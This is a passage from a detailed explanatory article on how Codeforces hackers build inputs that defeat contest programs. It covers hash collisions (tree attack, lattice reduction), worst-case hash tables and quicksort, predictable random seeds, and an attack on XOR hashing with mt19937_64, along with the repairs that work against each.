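is divisible by M. The hacker needs whole numbers d_j that make this true, that aren't all zero, and that are small enough to be differences between letters. With 26 letters, this means between −25 and 25.

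The tree attack uses only −1, 0 and 1. It sorts the remainders of the powers of P, subtracts neighbours from each other, and repeats this on the differences, which quickly become small. Take M = 97 and P = 5. The first eight powers, starting with P^0, leave the remainders 1, 5, 25, 28, 43, 21, 8 and 40. In order of size these are 1, 5, 8, 21, 25, 28, 40 and 43, and subtracting within neighbouring pairs gives 4, 13, 3 and 3. The two 3s cancel:

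(28 − 25) − (43 − 40) = 0, or P^3 − P^2 − P^4 + P^7 = 0 modulo 97.

One string gets a B wherever the sign is plus, and the other gets a B wherever it is minus. The resulting strings, AAABAAAB and AABABAAA, both have the hash 68.

For the prime 2^61 − 1, dacin21 needed strings of 2,048 letters with this method. A variant that keeps about 100,000 small differences at each step, instead of one, found a collision between strings of 128 letters in around 0.4 seconds.

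Lattice reduction can attack many hashes at once. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some vectors, and the LLL and BKZ algorithms search it for short vectors. The hacker makes one vector for each position j in the string. It has a 1 in place j and zeros in the other places, followed by one extra entry for each hash in the target program. That entry is the remainder of P^j modulo that hash's modulus, multiplied by a large constant C. A few more vectors, each containing C times one of the moduli, let the algorithm subtract multiples of that modulus.

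Every combination of these vectors lists the numbers d_j, followed by C times each hash of the difference. Since C is large, any vector with a nonzero hash is long. A short vector is therefore likely to have small d_j and zeros in all the extra entries, as the hacker needs. Finally, the hacker chooses two letters at each position whose codes differ by d_j.

purplesyringa used this to break ten prime moduli near 10^9 at the same time, with strings of 90 letters, in less than two seconds on a slow laptop. The result is close to the shortest length at which a collision is certain to exist. Ten such hashes have about 10^90 possible combinations of values, and strings of 26 letters first outnumber them at a length of about 64. Adding more fixed hashes is therefore a weak defence, since each one only makes the hacker's string a little longer. Lattice reduction does much worse on small alphabets,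 and purplesyringa found it extremely difficult to produce tests with fewer than eight letters. In a problem whose strings contain only zeros and ones, the hacker has to fall back on the tree attack or on breaking one hash at a time.

dacin21 began the 2018 post after the open hacking phase of Codeforces Round 494, during which it had become clear how to break many of the solutions to problem F. dacin21 had to go to bed with quite a few of them still unhacked. Readers then supplied stronger attacks in the comments, and the post's revision history shows that dacin21 added the tree attack three days after publication and lattice reduction two days later.

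One commenter was unconcerned because double hashing had never failed them. They used 10^9 + 7 and 10^9 + 9 as moduli and what they called random primes, such as 737 or 3079, as bases. dacin21 replied that this was fine for random input, but that somebody might hack the program if it didn't choose new random bases on each run. The commenter's past accepted solutions don't show that the constants are safe, because nobody would have built a test against them before seeing them, and the commenter had now published them.

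An old anti-hash test in a permanent test suite may therefore protect against very few programs. A Thue-Morse string catches every program that relies on overflow, including future ones, but a birthday collision for P = 31 and M = 10^9 + 7 is almost useless for testing a program with P = 37. purplesyringa estimated that strings covering every base for that modulus would need about 3.2 billion letters in total, even if someone could find the best ones. Problem setters can include collisions for the most popular constants, but contestants can choose others.

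### Drawing the base at random

The standard defence is to draw P at random each time the program runs. A hacker can still read the source code, but has to submit the input before the program chooses P. If the program draws P uniformly from 1 to p − 1, for a prime p no smaller than the alphabet, the limit on roots means that at most n − 1 of the p − 1 choices make a given pair of strings collide. The probability of a collision is therefore at most (n − 1)/(p − 1), the bound that *A Textbook Solution for Dynamic Strings* (2024) states for this kind of hash. For n = 100,000 and p = 10^9 + 7, this is about one in 10,000.

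The bound holds for every pair of strings, including those chosen by a hacker. It also extends to strings of different lengths, since *High Speed Hashing for Integers and Strings* (2015) shows that these collide only if the base is a root of the difference between their polynomials. However, if the letter A has the code 0, the strings A and AA both hash to 0 for every base, so real programs number their letters from 1 or store the length with the hash.

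For some primes, a hacker can reach the bound with two strings of n letters that are all A except for one B, which comes first in one string and last in the other. Their hashes differ by P^(n−1) − 1. If n − 1 divides p − 1, this difference has exactly n − 1 roots modulo p. For p = 97 and n = 9, the two strings collide for 8 of the 96 possible bases, or one in 12. For p = 10^9 + 7, p − 1 is the product of the primes 2 and 500,000,003, so the two strings collide for at most two bases unless they are over 500 million letters long. A commenter on dacin21's post reported a proof that bad pairs exist for this prime too, but knew no practical way to find them.

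This has led to disagreement about which prime to use. purplesyringa recommends primes for which p − 1 has no small factors apart from 2, and therefore accepts 10^9 + 7 but advises against 10^9 + 9, 998,244,353 and 2^31 − 1. The argument concerns strings that repeat a single letter and differ only in length, such as AAA and AAAAA. Modulo 10^9 + 9, the powers of 86 repeat after about 750,000 steps, so two such strings collide if their lengths differ by that number. Storing the length with the hash prevents these collisions.

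Another user, commenting on dacin21's post, had also urged contestants to use primes of this type and avoid 2^61 − 1, but withdrew the main argument after someone found a mistake in it. dacin21 saw little reason to rely on a prime for which nobody has yet found a bad pair when a larger one gives a provable guarantee. With p = 2^61 − 1, the chance that two different strings of 100,000 letters collide is at most about 4 in 10^14, whatever the factors of p − 1. dacin21 measured the extra running time at about 5% compared with a 30-bit modulus. For comparing strings of equal length, 2^61 − 1 seems the better choice.

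The number of comparisons matters as much as the modulus. Zlobober worked through two cases for a single modulus near 10^9, assuming that hashes behave like random numbers. If a program compares 100,000 pairs of different strings, it has about one chance in 10,000 of making a mistake on a test, and about a 99% chance of passing a suite of 100 tests. If it has to decide whether 100,000 strings are all different, it compares about 5 billion pairs, and on average five of them collide. By the birthday formula, the program then fails more than 99% of the time. Any test with that many different strings can cause this failure without a hacker designing it, and drawing the base at random doesn't help.

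The guaranteed bound is more pessimistic because it also grows with the length of the strings. For 100,000 comparisons of strings with 100,000 letters, the bounds for a single prime near 10^9 add up to about 10, which guarantees nothing. Such programs usually pass anyway because most strings are far from the worst case. With two independent random bases, the total falls to about one in 1,000. With a single random base modulo 2^61 − 1, the 45 billion pairs among 300,000 strings of that length produce a collision in at most about one run in 500.

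A random base protects only against an attacker who doesn't know the base when choosing the input. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* considers an adversary who can see a program's internal values as it runs, and recommends replacing polynomial hashes with cryptographic ones, for which nobody knows a feasible way to find collisions. A hacker on Codeforces can't see those values, but can sometimes predict the base from how a program seeds its random number generator, and then all the attacks on known bases work again.

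Random bases also don't protect a program that hashes only modulo 2^64, since the Thue-Morse string causes collisions for every base. dacin21 knew of no practical hack against a program that combines 2^64 with a prime near 10^9 and a properly random base. The best idea would have needed a string of about 300 million letters. dacin21 still preferred hashes with a proof behind them, because someone might find a better attack.

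## Inputs that slow hash tables and sorting to their worst case

A program that compares strings only by their hashes gives a wrong answer when two different strings have the same hash. A hash table, by contrast, uses a key's hash only to choose where to put the key, and then compares the key itself with the others in that place, so collisions slow the program but don't change its answer. With enough collisions, a correct program runs past the time limit. Some inputs also make library sorting routines far slower than usual.

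### How GCC's hash table places a key

GCC, a widely used C++ compiler, comes with two common hash tables: unordered_set, which stores keys, and unordered_map, which stores a value with each key. Both place their keys in numbered buckets. neal, who explained the attack on Codeforces, read GCC's source code and found that the hash of an integer is the integer itself. The table divides this hash by the number of buckets, a prime, and uses the remainder as the bucket number. In a table with 13 buckets, the keys 5, 18 and 31 all go into bucket 5.

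Before inserting a key, the table compares it with the keys already in its bucket to check for duplicates. Random keys spread out, so this takes about one comparison on average. If all n keys share a bucket, the second key needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2, or about n²/2. The counting problem allows only 2,000 numbers, so the total would be about 2 million comparisons, which take a few milliseconds. With 200,000 numbers, it could reach 20 billion.

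Multiples of a prime p all leave remainder 0 when divided by p, so they share a bucket, but only while the table has exactly p buckets. In the 2021 version of the Free Software Foundation's *hashtable_c++0x.cc*, the part of GCC's library that chooses table sizes, a table starts with 13 buckets. When the keys outnumber the buckets, the table grows to the first prime at least twice its current size on a built-in list. It skips most of the list, and a table with a different starting size would use different primes.

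neal gave two primes that work, 126271 for GCC 6 and earlier and 107897 for GCC 7 and later. djm03178 later listed the larger sizes for three of the C++ options on Codeforces, which use different versions of GCC. Under each option, a growing table moves down the column.

| G++14 | G++17 | G++20 |
|---|---|---|
| 823 | 709 | 541 |
| 1741 | 1493 | 1109 |
| 3739 | 3209 | 2357 |
| 7517 | 6427 | 5087 |
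| 15173 | 12983 | 10273 |
| 30727 | 26267 | 20753 |
| 62233 | 53201 | 42043 |
| 126271 | 107897 | 85229 |
| 256279 | 218971 | 172933 |

The G++20 column contains neither of neal's primes, so "GCC 7 and later" is out of date. A G++20 program handles multiples of 107897 as quickly as any other keys.

### Limits on the keys

Suppose a problem allows keys up to 10^9 and a total of 200,000 keys over all test cases in one input. Only 5,782 positive multiples of 172,933 are within the key limit. Repeating them doesn't help, because a G++20 table grows to 172,933 buckets only when it holds more than 85,229 different keys.

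djm03178 chose 20753 instead. The table has 20,753 buckets from the insertion of the 10,274th key to that of the 20,753rd. The first 10,273 multiples go into smaller tables, where they spread out, so only the other 10,480 are slow to insert. The first of these meets 10,273 keys in its bucket and the last meets 20,752. The whole case takes

10,273 + 10,274 + … + 20,752 ≈ 1.63 × 10^8 comparisons.

One more key would make the table grow to 42,043 buckets and scatter the multiples again. djm03178 had first inserted 48,185 multiples, as many as fit below 10^9, and estimated that four such cases would take about 5.2 seconds. Stopping at 20,753 keys left room for nine cases, which took about 11.7 seconds. Either way, a case takes about 1.3 seconds, because the extra 27,432 keys add almost no time.

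The same calculation for the neighbouring primes gives much lower totals:

| Prime | Multiples up to 10^9 | Keys used per case | Comparisons per case | Cases that fit | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10273 | 97,342 | 10,273 | 4.0 × 10^7 | 19 | 7.6 × 10^8 |
| 20753 | 48,185 | 20,753 | 1.63 × 10^8 | 9 | 1.46 × 10^9 |
| 42043 | 23,785 | 23,785 | 6.8 × 10^7 | 8 | 5.4 × 10^8 |
| 85229 | 11,733 | The table never reaches this size | – | – | – |

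If a problem allows repeated keys, a hacker can fill one bucket and then repeatedly insert one of its keys. djm03178 inserted 20,754 multiples of 42043 in G++20 and then repeated one of them 100,000 times. Repeating the last key took 0.003 seconds, but repeating the second-to-last exceeded the time limit. djm03178 wasn't sure why. The 2026 version of the Free Software Foundation's *bits/hashtable.h* suggests an explanation. A new key goes to the front of its bucket, and the table reverses the order of the keys it moves when it grows. The 20,754th key triggers the growth and then goes in at the front, while the key before it ends up at the back. Each search for that earlier key therefore passes all the others first.

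Tight limits on key values protect a program fairly well. If keys can't exceed 10^6, only 901 multiples of 1109 are available, and each repeated insertion needs at most about 900 comparisons. djm03178 found that such tests usually don't slow the program enough for a hack to succeed.

### Why adding a random number fails

The simplest defence is to use C++'s map or set, which keep their keys in a balanced search tree. With 200,000 keys, a search takes roughly 18 comparisons, whatever the input. djm03178 recommends this in most cases.

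Contestants who want to keep the hash table can give it their own hash function. Adding a random number r, different on each run, to every key doesn't help, because keys with the same remainder modulo p still have the same remainder afterwards. If a = b + kp, then a + r = (b + r) + kp. All the keys move together from bucket 0 to some other bucket, and the program is as slow as before.

Multiplying the keys by a random odd number, or XORing them with a random number, would probably scatter the multiples of a prime. But neal warns that neither protects gp_hash_table, a faster hash table in GCC's library. Its size is a power of two, so the bucket depends only on the last bits of the hash, and keys with the same last bits still share them after either operation.

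neal also showed how to break a more elaborate function, which XORs the key with a random number and then XORs the result with a copy of itself shifted right by 16 bits. The attack uses keys of the form k × 2^16 + k. The shift puts one copy of k on top of the other, so they cancel in the last 16 bits and leave the same random pattern for every key.

neal recommends splitmix64, a function designed by Sebastiano Vigna, with a seed taken from a high-precision clock when the program starts. The program adds the seed to the key, and splitmix64 adds a fixed constant. It then XORs the number with a shifted copy of itself three times, multiplying by a large odd constant after each of the first two. Ideally, changing any bit of the key then changes each bit of the result with a probability of one half. With this function, neal's test program handled 200,000 multiples of either prime in under 0.04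 seconds.

Splitmix64 needs a seed because every one of its steps is reversible. Without a seed, a hacker could choose colliding results and compute the keys that produce them. USACO Guide, a training site for the USA Computing Olympiad, therefore warns that no deterministic hash function is safe where open hacking is allowed.

Another user suggested calling reserve() to enlarge the table before inserting anything. This worked against both of neal's primes, but neal then used multiples of 1056323 to slow the program from 0.043 seconds to 1.149. Calling reserve() only changes which prime is bad, and a hacker can see the call in the source code.

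### Emptying a table thousands of times

Programs for problems with many test cases often keep one table and call clear() before each case. In GCC's library, clear() removes the keys and then resets every bucket, including those already empty, but it doesn't shrink the table.

djm03178 inserted 200,000 keys into a G++20 table and then called clear() 100,000 times, which took 5.95 seconds. By the growth rule, the table had at least 345,866 buckets, so the program reset at least 34 billion of them. The keys needed no special pattern. To use this as a hack, a hacker puts one large case first and follows it with as many tiny ones as the problem allows. If it allows only 10,000 cases, the same speed implies a delay of about 0.6 seconds, which most programs would survive.

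A good hash function does not prevent the slowdown that clear() can cause. One commenter asked why a friend's program had failed even though it used splitmix64 with a random seed. djm03178 suspected the call to clear(), and removing it solved the problem. Creating a new table for each test case avoids the slowdown.

GCC's developers have known about this since October 2015, when Derevenets (2015) filed the bug report *std::unordered_map::clear should take time linear in the number of elements*. A program that inserted a million keys and called clear() 1,000 times took 4.0 seconds with GCC's library and 0.17 seconds with libc++, the LLVM project's library. One developer replied that the real issue was that clear() doesn't shrink the table. Derevenets answered that libc++ doesn't shrink its table either and is still fast.

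The bug also prompted *Wording of unordered container's clear() method complexity*, a proposal to the C++ standards committee's library working group (LWG) to specify that the time for clear() should grow with the number of elements. The proposal has the status "C++17". GCC's 2026 source still resets every bucket, so the attack still works.

### Hash tables in Python and Java

Python's dictionaries and sets are also hash tables. user14767553 described two attacks on them after uphacking many Python solutions to one problem.

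The first attack uses keys with identical hashes. For a non-negative integer, Python's hash is the remainder modulo 2^31 − 1 in 32-bit versions and modulo 2^61 − 1 in 64-bit versions, so all multiples of the modulus have the hash 0. If a problem allows keys up to 10^18, there are over 400 million usable multiples of 2^31 − 1. But 2^61 − 1 is about 2.3 × 10^18, so the only multiple of it in that range is 0. The attack can therefore break a program under 32-bit Python but have no effect on it under 64-bit Python.

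The second attack works with small keys. CPython, the standard version of Python, stores a dictionary's keys in numbered slots, and the number of slots is a power of two. If a key's first slot is full, CPython checks others in a fixed order, going from slot i to slot 5i + 1 plus a number that depends on the key's higher bits, modulo the table size. In a table with 8 slots, CPython checks slots 0, 1, 6, 7, 4, 5, 2 and 3 for the key 8. The keys 0, 1, 6, 7 and 4 each go in the slot with their own number, so once they are in the table, a search for 8 passes five full slots before it reaches an empty one.

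On a larger scale this is ruinous. Python expands the table when it is two-thirds full, so 100,000 keys occupy a table of 262,144 slots. Suppose they fill the first 100,000 slots that another key would try. If the rest of the input repeats that key 100,000 times, the program takes about 10 billion steps. The keys that block the slots can all be below 262,144, so an upper limit of 10^9 is no obstacle. (A set checks several neighbouring slots before it jumps, so the hacker uses runs of consecutive numbers.)

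user14767553 builds such tests greedily. For each new key, a generator draws random candidates, simulates inserting them and keeps the one that takes the most steps. It then repeats the last key for the rest of the input. user14767553 couldn't slow PyPy, another version of Python, in this way with small keys, but other contestants later managed it.

According to user14767553, inserting the keys in random order is enough to stop this second attack. The repeated key makes up much of the input, so it then probably enters the table early, before the other keys can block its slots. USACO Guide recommends XORing every key with a random number. That works here because the attack requires the keys to occupy particular slots, whereas the multiples of GCC's prime only have to share a bucket. Converting the keys to strings also works, since Python randomises string hashes, but it is slower.

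According to USACO Guide, Java's hash tables aren't vulnerable to the integer attack on GCC, but they can be vulnerable when the keys are pairs of numbers. Java's Objects.hash turns the pair (a, b) into 961 + 31a + b, so every pair of the form (i, −31i) has the hash 961. Inserting 100,000 of these took over 5 seconds, compared with about 0.2 seconds for pairs of the form (i, 0).

### McIlroy's adversary for quicksort

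Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, separates the items below it from those above it, and sorts the two parts in the same way. If the parts are about equal in size, sorting n items takes on the order of n log n comparisons. If the pivot is always close to the smallest item, one part stays nearly as large as before, and the number of comparisons grows like n². Most library versions of quicksort are deterministic, as research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008) points out, so each must have bad inputs.

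McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, found a way to construct worst-case inputs for quicksort without studying the sorting code. C's qsort function compares items only by calling a function that the programmer supplies, so McIlroy wrote one that assigns the items' values during the sort.

At first no item has a value, and McIlroy calls such items "gas". When qsort compares two gas items, the function gives one of them a fixed value, higher than any fixed so far. An item with a fixed value always counts as smaller than gas. The function tries to fix the pivot early by choosing the gas item that most recently took part in a comparison and remained gas. Once the pivot has a value, it counts as smaller than almost everything that remains. The final values form an ordinary list of numbers that makes qsort slow.

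The version in Digital Unix takes the middle item as pivot. Against it, the function fixed two values per round, so the large part shrank by only two, and the total for an even n was (n − 1) + (n − 3) + … + 1 = n²/4 comparisons. For 200,000 items that is 10 billion comparisons, while n log₂ n is about 3.5 million. Taking the median of three items as the pivot did no better. A version by Jon Bentley that examines more items before choosing a pivot needed about 0.088n² comparisons.

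McIlroy's method works even if the sort picks its pivots at random, because the comparison function responds to each choice as the sort makes it. But a hacker has to submit the whole list in advance. A randomised sort would pick different pivots on the next run, so the list would most likely be harmless.

Other sorts avoid the worst case altogether. OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test program based on McIlroy's code, gives these counts for 4,096 items:

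| Sort | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Quicksort with random pivots | 8,388,649 |
| Bentley and McIlroy's quicksort | 1,645,585 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Heapsort | 48,233 |

Introsort starts as quicksort and switches to heapsort if the recursion gets too deep. Heapsort always takes on the order of n log n steps. Microsoft's C++ library used this method with a limit of 1.5 × log₂ n levels, but *Quicksort killer sequence* (2010) describes how the library's 2005 and 2008 versions could still become quadratic in debug builds, where extra error checks slowed heapsort itself to quadratic time. Microsoft fixed this in the 2010 version.

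### Java's sort for primitive arrays

Java's Arrays.sort sorts objects with a merge sort, which has no quadratic worst case. For arrays of the primitive types int and long, older versions used a deterministic quicksort with two pivots. *Java Long vs long TLE* discusses a program that timed out with long and passed with Long, the object version of the same type.

Java doesn't let the programmer supply a comparison function for primitive types, so McIlroy's method needs a modified copy of the sort. dalex published a generator of such tests about 14 years ago and warned that some array sizes gave lists that were easy to sort. In December 2018, MZuenni used it to hack solutions to the second problem of a Div. 3 round. An organiser commented that they usually included such tests, but had raised the problem's limits just before the round and forgotten about Java.

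The exact length of the array being sorted matters. The user __declspec had a generator that broke a program with an int array but failed against one with a long array. It failed because the second program left the first position of its array empty and therefore sorted n + 1 items, not because of the type. According to a commenter, generating a list for n + 1 items and printing only the last n was enough.

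Contestants can avoid the worst case by shuffling the array before sorting it, or by using Integer objects or Collections.sort. A radix sort, which distributes numbers by their digits, also works. But the commenter's version goes through 2^16 buckets every time it runs, so it can time out on 10,000 small test cases for much the same reason as clear().

Newer versions of Java have removed the weakness. Oracle described the older sort as taking n log n time on "many data sets" that slow other quicksorts, but in the Java 15 source it describes the sort as taking n log n time "on all data sets". The change came in Java 14, according to *Dual-pivot quicksort improvements* (Bateman, 2019). *The final version of Dual-Pivot Quicksort* (Yaroslavskiy, 2019) explains that the new sort switches to heapsort when its running time starts to become quadratic. The new sort also takes its pivots from different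 positions, so a list built for the old version is unlikely to produce bad pivots.

The old attack was still in use in February 2025. In *Hacking Java 8 QuickSort*, macaquedev (2025) asked why a simple pattern had failed to slow a program, and another user then hacked the program with a dedicated generator.

### The same test on another toolchain

Such a test depends on the compiler or interpreter, the version of its library and sometimes the word size of the machine. One commenter on neal's post multiplied each of 200,000 random numbers by 107897 and inserted the results into a G++17 table. This took more than 10 seconds with random numbers up to 10^5, more than 2 seconds with numbers up to 10^6, and less than 0.1 seconds with numbers up to 10^9.

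neal explained that hashes on Codeforces had only 32 bits at the time. A key above 2^32 lost its upper bits and was no longer a multiple of the prime. Each time the products pass another multiple of 2^32, they move to a different bucket. The first set of keys therefore falls into 3 buckets, the second into 26 and the third into about 25,000. With 64-bit hashes, all three sets would stay in one bucket.

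The same test can give different results even on the same judge. For a time, some Codeforces servers ran Java 6 submissions under Java 7. An anti-quicksort test that took about two seconds on one server took no measurable time on another, and at least one hack failed as a result.

The verdict "time limit exceeded" on such a test therefore depends on both the program and the software that ran it. A program that failed an old test on Java 8 can pass it unchanged on Java 15, which matters to anyone who reuses judges' tests and verdicts in a dataset. Contests also differ in whether they use these tests. According to USACO Guide, no USA Computing Olympiad problem has included an anti-hash test, so an unprotected hash table that passes there can still fail on Codeforces.

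## Tests against programs that use random numbers

A random base protects a string hash against any input chosen before the program draws the base, unless whoever chose the input could predict the draw. The same condition applies to every program that relies on random numbers.

Predicting a program's random numbers gives a hacker more power than watching them. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026), the white-box adversary watches an algorithm's internal values as it runs, but sees its random bits only after each step. Some randomized algorithms still work against this adversary, and *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* gives one for finding the most frequent items in a long stream. Random choices give no protection against a hacker who can predict every random number.

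A test writer can predict a contest program's random numbers because they usually come from a pseudorandom generator, which computes each number from an internal state by a fixed rule. The seed determines the starting state, so the same seed always produces the same numbers. A program with a fixed seed is deterministic, so it passes or fails a given input consistently on every run.

### Interactive LowerBound

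Codeforces problem 843B, Interactive LowerBound, appeared in August 2017 in a round for the trading firm AIM Tech. In an interactive problem, the program exchanges messages with the judge as it runs. The judge holds an increasing list of up to 50,000 numbers, scattered over numbered positions. Querying a position returns the number there and the position of the next number in the list. The program must find the smallest number that is at least a given value x, using at most 1,999 queries.

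The intended solution queries 1,000 random positions, picks the largest number it found below x, and follows the list from there. It fails only if every random query misses the 1,000 or so numbers just before the answer. With 50,000 numbers, the probability of this is about (49/50)^1000, or 1.7 in a billion.

Several commenters on the announcement explained that no deterministic method works on every list. A hacker can work out which positions the program will query, then put those positions at the start of the list and the answer at the end. The program then has 999 queries left to cover about 49,000 steps.

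Um_nik (2017), in *Randomized solutions vs Hacks*, complained that people were hacking programs that use random numbers by abusing Codeforces's page for running code. A hacker replied that they didn't need that page. Their target program had seeded the random number generator mt19937 with 228 and used it to choose 1,000 positions. Codeforces accepts test generators written in the same language as the target program, so the hacker copied those few lines into a test generator and got the same positions.

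Many contestants had seeded their programs with time(0), which returns the current time in whole seconds. A hacker can't read such a seed in the source code, but only a few seeds are plausible because the judge normally runs a hack soon after receiving it. One commenter described how to defeat 20 seeds with one list. Together, the 20 seeds lead to at most 20,000 queried positions, which all fit at the start of a list of 50,000. The hack succeeds if the judge runs the program within the 20 seconds those seeds cover.

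Another weakness affected programs regardless of their seed. On Codeforces, C++'s rand() returned at most 32,767, so a program that used it directly could never query the last 17,000 or so positions. This would do no harm if the list were scattered at random, because a query would still be equally likely to hit any given stretch of the list. But several contestants failed pretest 6 and blamed rand(), which suggests that the end of the list in that test was in positions that rand() couldn't reach.

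The setters had also prepared tests against clock() and the most popular fixed seeds, but these were no longer in the suite. Some protection did come back, since a user who later resubmitted an accepted program without its call to srand(), which seeds rand(), got "wrong answer", and someone explained that the suite contained a test against the default sequence. Such a test is useful for years because every program that doesn't seed rand() draws the same numbers. A test against the seed 228 catches few other programs, and a test against 20 particular seconds stops working against time-seeded programs once those seconds have passed.

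### Subway Pursuit

The same thing happened a year later with problem 1039B, Subway Pursuit. A train is at one of N stations in a line, and between queries it can move up to K stations, where K is at most 10. A query names a range of stations, and the judge reports whether the train is in it. Within 4,500 queries, the program must make one that names only the station where the train is at that moment.

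neal explained the usual solution after the round. The program halves the range of possible stations with each query, then widens it by K on both sides because the train may have moved. This can't reduce the range to one station, so the program stops at about 6K and guesses a station at random. If the guess is wrong, the range has grown to 8K. One more query halves it to 4K, and the train's next move brings it back to 6K.

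With K = 10, each guess uses two queries and has about one chance in 60 of finding the train. The program can make roughly 2,200 guesses, and the probability that all of them fail is about 1 in 10^16.

The calculation assumes that the train's route doesn't depend on the guesses. If the program is deterministic, a hacker can run it in advance and plan a route that avoids its guesses. The simplest of neal's hacks uses N = 2 and K = 1. The range is so small that the program starts guessing at once, and the train always goes to the station that the program won't guess.

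For programs seeded with the time in seconds, neal proposed N = 11 and K = 10. The hacker computes the guesses for each of the next ten seconds. At every step, these ten sequences name at most ten of the 11 stations, so at least one is free, and the train can reach it from any other station in a single move. neal had at first suggested 30 stations and 29 seconds, but a commenter pointed out that a train limited to ten stations per move might be too far from the free one. (neal didn't have time to try this during the contest.)

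### Seeds that a hacker can't guess

neal's remedy was to seed the generator from a high-precision clock, C++'s steady_clock. If it counts nanoseconds, ten seconds contain 10 billion possible values. Avoiding the guesses for ten seeds takes 11 stations, and no test could avoid the guesses for billions. The address of a newly allocated variable on the heap, the memory that a program requests while running, also works as a seed because it should differ from run to run. neal likes to combine the two.

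A good seed helps only if the program uses the generator it seeds. One commenter's program seeded mt19937 from the clock but still drew its numbers from rand(). Another contestant called srand(time(0)) inside the function that returned each random number, so every call within the same second restarted the sequence and returned the same number. The contestant lost an hour and made three incorrect submissions because of this mistake.

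C++ provides random_device to produce unpredictable numbers, but the language standard lets it use a pseudorandom generator if the system has no source of them. In 2017, contestants discovered that random_device returned a fixed sequence on Codeforces, where C++ programs were compiled with MinGW, a Windows version of GCC.

xiaruize ran into this again in 2024. Somebody had hacked a program that took its random numbers from random_device, although the official solution used the same hashing method. It had passed 40,000 trials at home, where random_device returned different numbers each time. On Codeforces under C++17, it returned the same number on every run. The same code passed under C++20 and C++23, but xiaruize couldn't tell whether those options were safe or whether nobody had yet built a hack for them. Someone quoted documentation saying that old versions of MinGW-w64 had this bug and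 that GCC 9.2 fixed it, which would explain the difference if the C++17 option used an older compiler.

Other languages are less prone to this. In a discussion that V--o_o--V started in 2018, a user who had checked Java, Python and D reported that all three seed their generators more or less unpredictably by default.

### An XOR hash that fails for every seed

An unpredictable seed does not always protect a program from hacks. In spring 2026, Sugar_fan published an attack on mt19937_64, the 64-bit version of neal's generator, that works for every seed. It targets XOR hashing, a common way to solve problem 2014H, Robin Hood Archery.

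The problem gives a list of numbers and many ranges within it. For each range, the program must decide whether every value occurs an even number of times. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ, so any number XORed with itself gives 0. The program assigns a random 64-bit number to each value and XORs the random numbers for the whole range. If every value occurs an even number of times, the random numbers cancel and the result is 0. Otherwise, with truly random numbers, the result is 0 with probability 1 in 2^64. XORing the values themselves would not work because 1, 2 and 3 XOR to 0 although each occurs once, as a commenter on RobinFromTheHood's editorial explained.

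A hacker who knows the seed can break this with very few values. Any 65 numbers of 64 bits include a group that XORs to 0, and Gaussian elimination finds it. To cover several seeds at once, the hacker joins the random numbers that each value would receive under those seeds into one longer number. Covering 300 seeds, one for each second in five minutes, takes at most 64 × 300 + 1 = 19,201 values. Sugar_fan's attack covers every possible seed with about as many values.

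It works because mt19937_64 makes its numbers by XORing bits of its state. Suppose a toy generator starts with three secret numbers, and each later number is the XOR of the numbers three and two places before it. If the first three are 5, 6 and 1, the fourth is 5 XOR 6, which is 3. The first, second and fourth numbers therefore XOR to 0, whatever the three secret numbers are.

For mt19937_64, let x be the starting state, written as a column of 19,937 bits. In arithmetic on the two-element field, which contains only 0 and 1, XOR is addition. Each step of the generator multiplies the state by a fixed matrix A, and another fixed matrix B turns the state into an output. The output number i is therefore

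o_i = B·A^i·x.

Suppose that a polynomial p(t) = a_0 + a_1·t + a_2·t² + …, with each coefficient 0 or 1, gives the zero matrix when A takes the place of t. XORing the outputs whose coefficient is 1 then gives

a_0·o_0 ⊕ a_1·o_1 ⊕ a_2·o_2 ⊕ … = B·p(A)·x = 0,

where ⊕ stands for XOR. The seed affects only x, so it makes no difference.

Every square matrix has a minimal polynomial, which is the lowest-degree nonzero polynomial that gives zero when the matrix is substituted into it. For mt19937_64, its degree is 19,937. To find the polynomial, Sugar_fan runs the generator with any seed and records the lowest bit of the first 2 × 19,937 outputs. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm then finds the shortest rule that produces each bit by XORing earlier ones. That rule corresponds to a factor of the minimal polynomial. Because the generator has the longest possible period, its minimal polynomial has no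 smaller factors, so the rule gives the whole polynomial.

The hacker now has a list of places in the random sequence whose numbers always XOR to 0, all within the first 19,938. If a program assigns random numbers to the values 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, the test lists each value that receives a number from one of those places once, and asks about that list as a range. Every value in it occurs once, so the right answer is "no", but the XOR is 0 and the program prints "yes". If the program instead draws a random number whenever it meets a new value, the hacker can first list all 19,938 values in order, then repeat the chosen ones and ask only about the repeats. This takes fewer than 40,000 entries, well within the problem's limit. Discarding some random numbers at the start doesn't prevent the hack, since the same pattern of places gives 0 wherever it begins.

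A program that first answers "no" for all ranges of odd length would get this test right, because the range has odd length. A polynomial with an even number of terms would have t + 1 as a factor, so the minimal polynomial has an odd number of terms. The hacker can get around this check by combining the pattern with a copy shifted by one place and dropping the places where they overlap. In the toy generator, the pattern 1, 2, 4 and its copy 2, 3, 5 combine into 1, 3, 4, 5, and the outputs at those places also XOR to 0.

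### Which repairs work

The attack works only if the program uses the outputs directly or changes them only in ways that preserve XOR. Dividing each output by 3 and dropping the remainder breaks the pattern. In the toy example, 5, 6 and 3 become 1, 2 and 1, which XOR to 2. Dividing by 2 removes only the last bit of each number, leaving 2, 3 and 1, which still XOR to 0. Taking remainders also breaks the pattern, unless the divisor is a power of two.

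| Change to the program | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Seed from a high-precision clock | None, since the attack works for every seed |
| Divide each output by 3 | Stops it |
| Divide by 2, 4, 8 and so on | None |
| Add 1 to each output | A modified attack succeeds over 99% of the time |
| Use splitmix64 instead | Stops it |
| Assign the random numbers to values in shuffled order | Stops it, if the hacker can't predict the shuffle |

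A commenter had first recommended adding 1, but another replied that this changes too little. Adding 1 flips only the last bit of an even number, so it flips one bit with probability one half, two bits with probability one quarter, and so on. Because the original numbers XOR to 0, the XOR of the new numbers equals the XOR of the flipped bits, which is usually very small. Sometimes it is 0, and one test can contain queries on up to 200,000 ranges. The first commenter then found a test within the problem's limits that produced a collision with a probability of over 99%.

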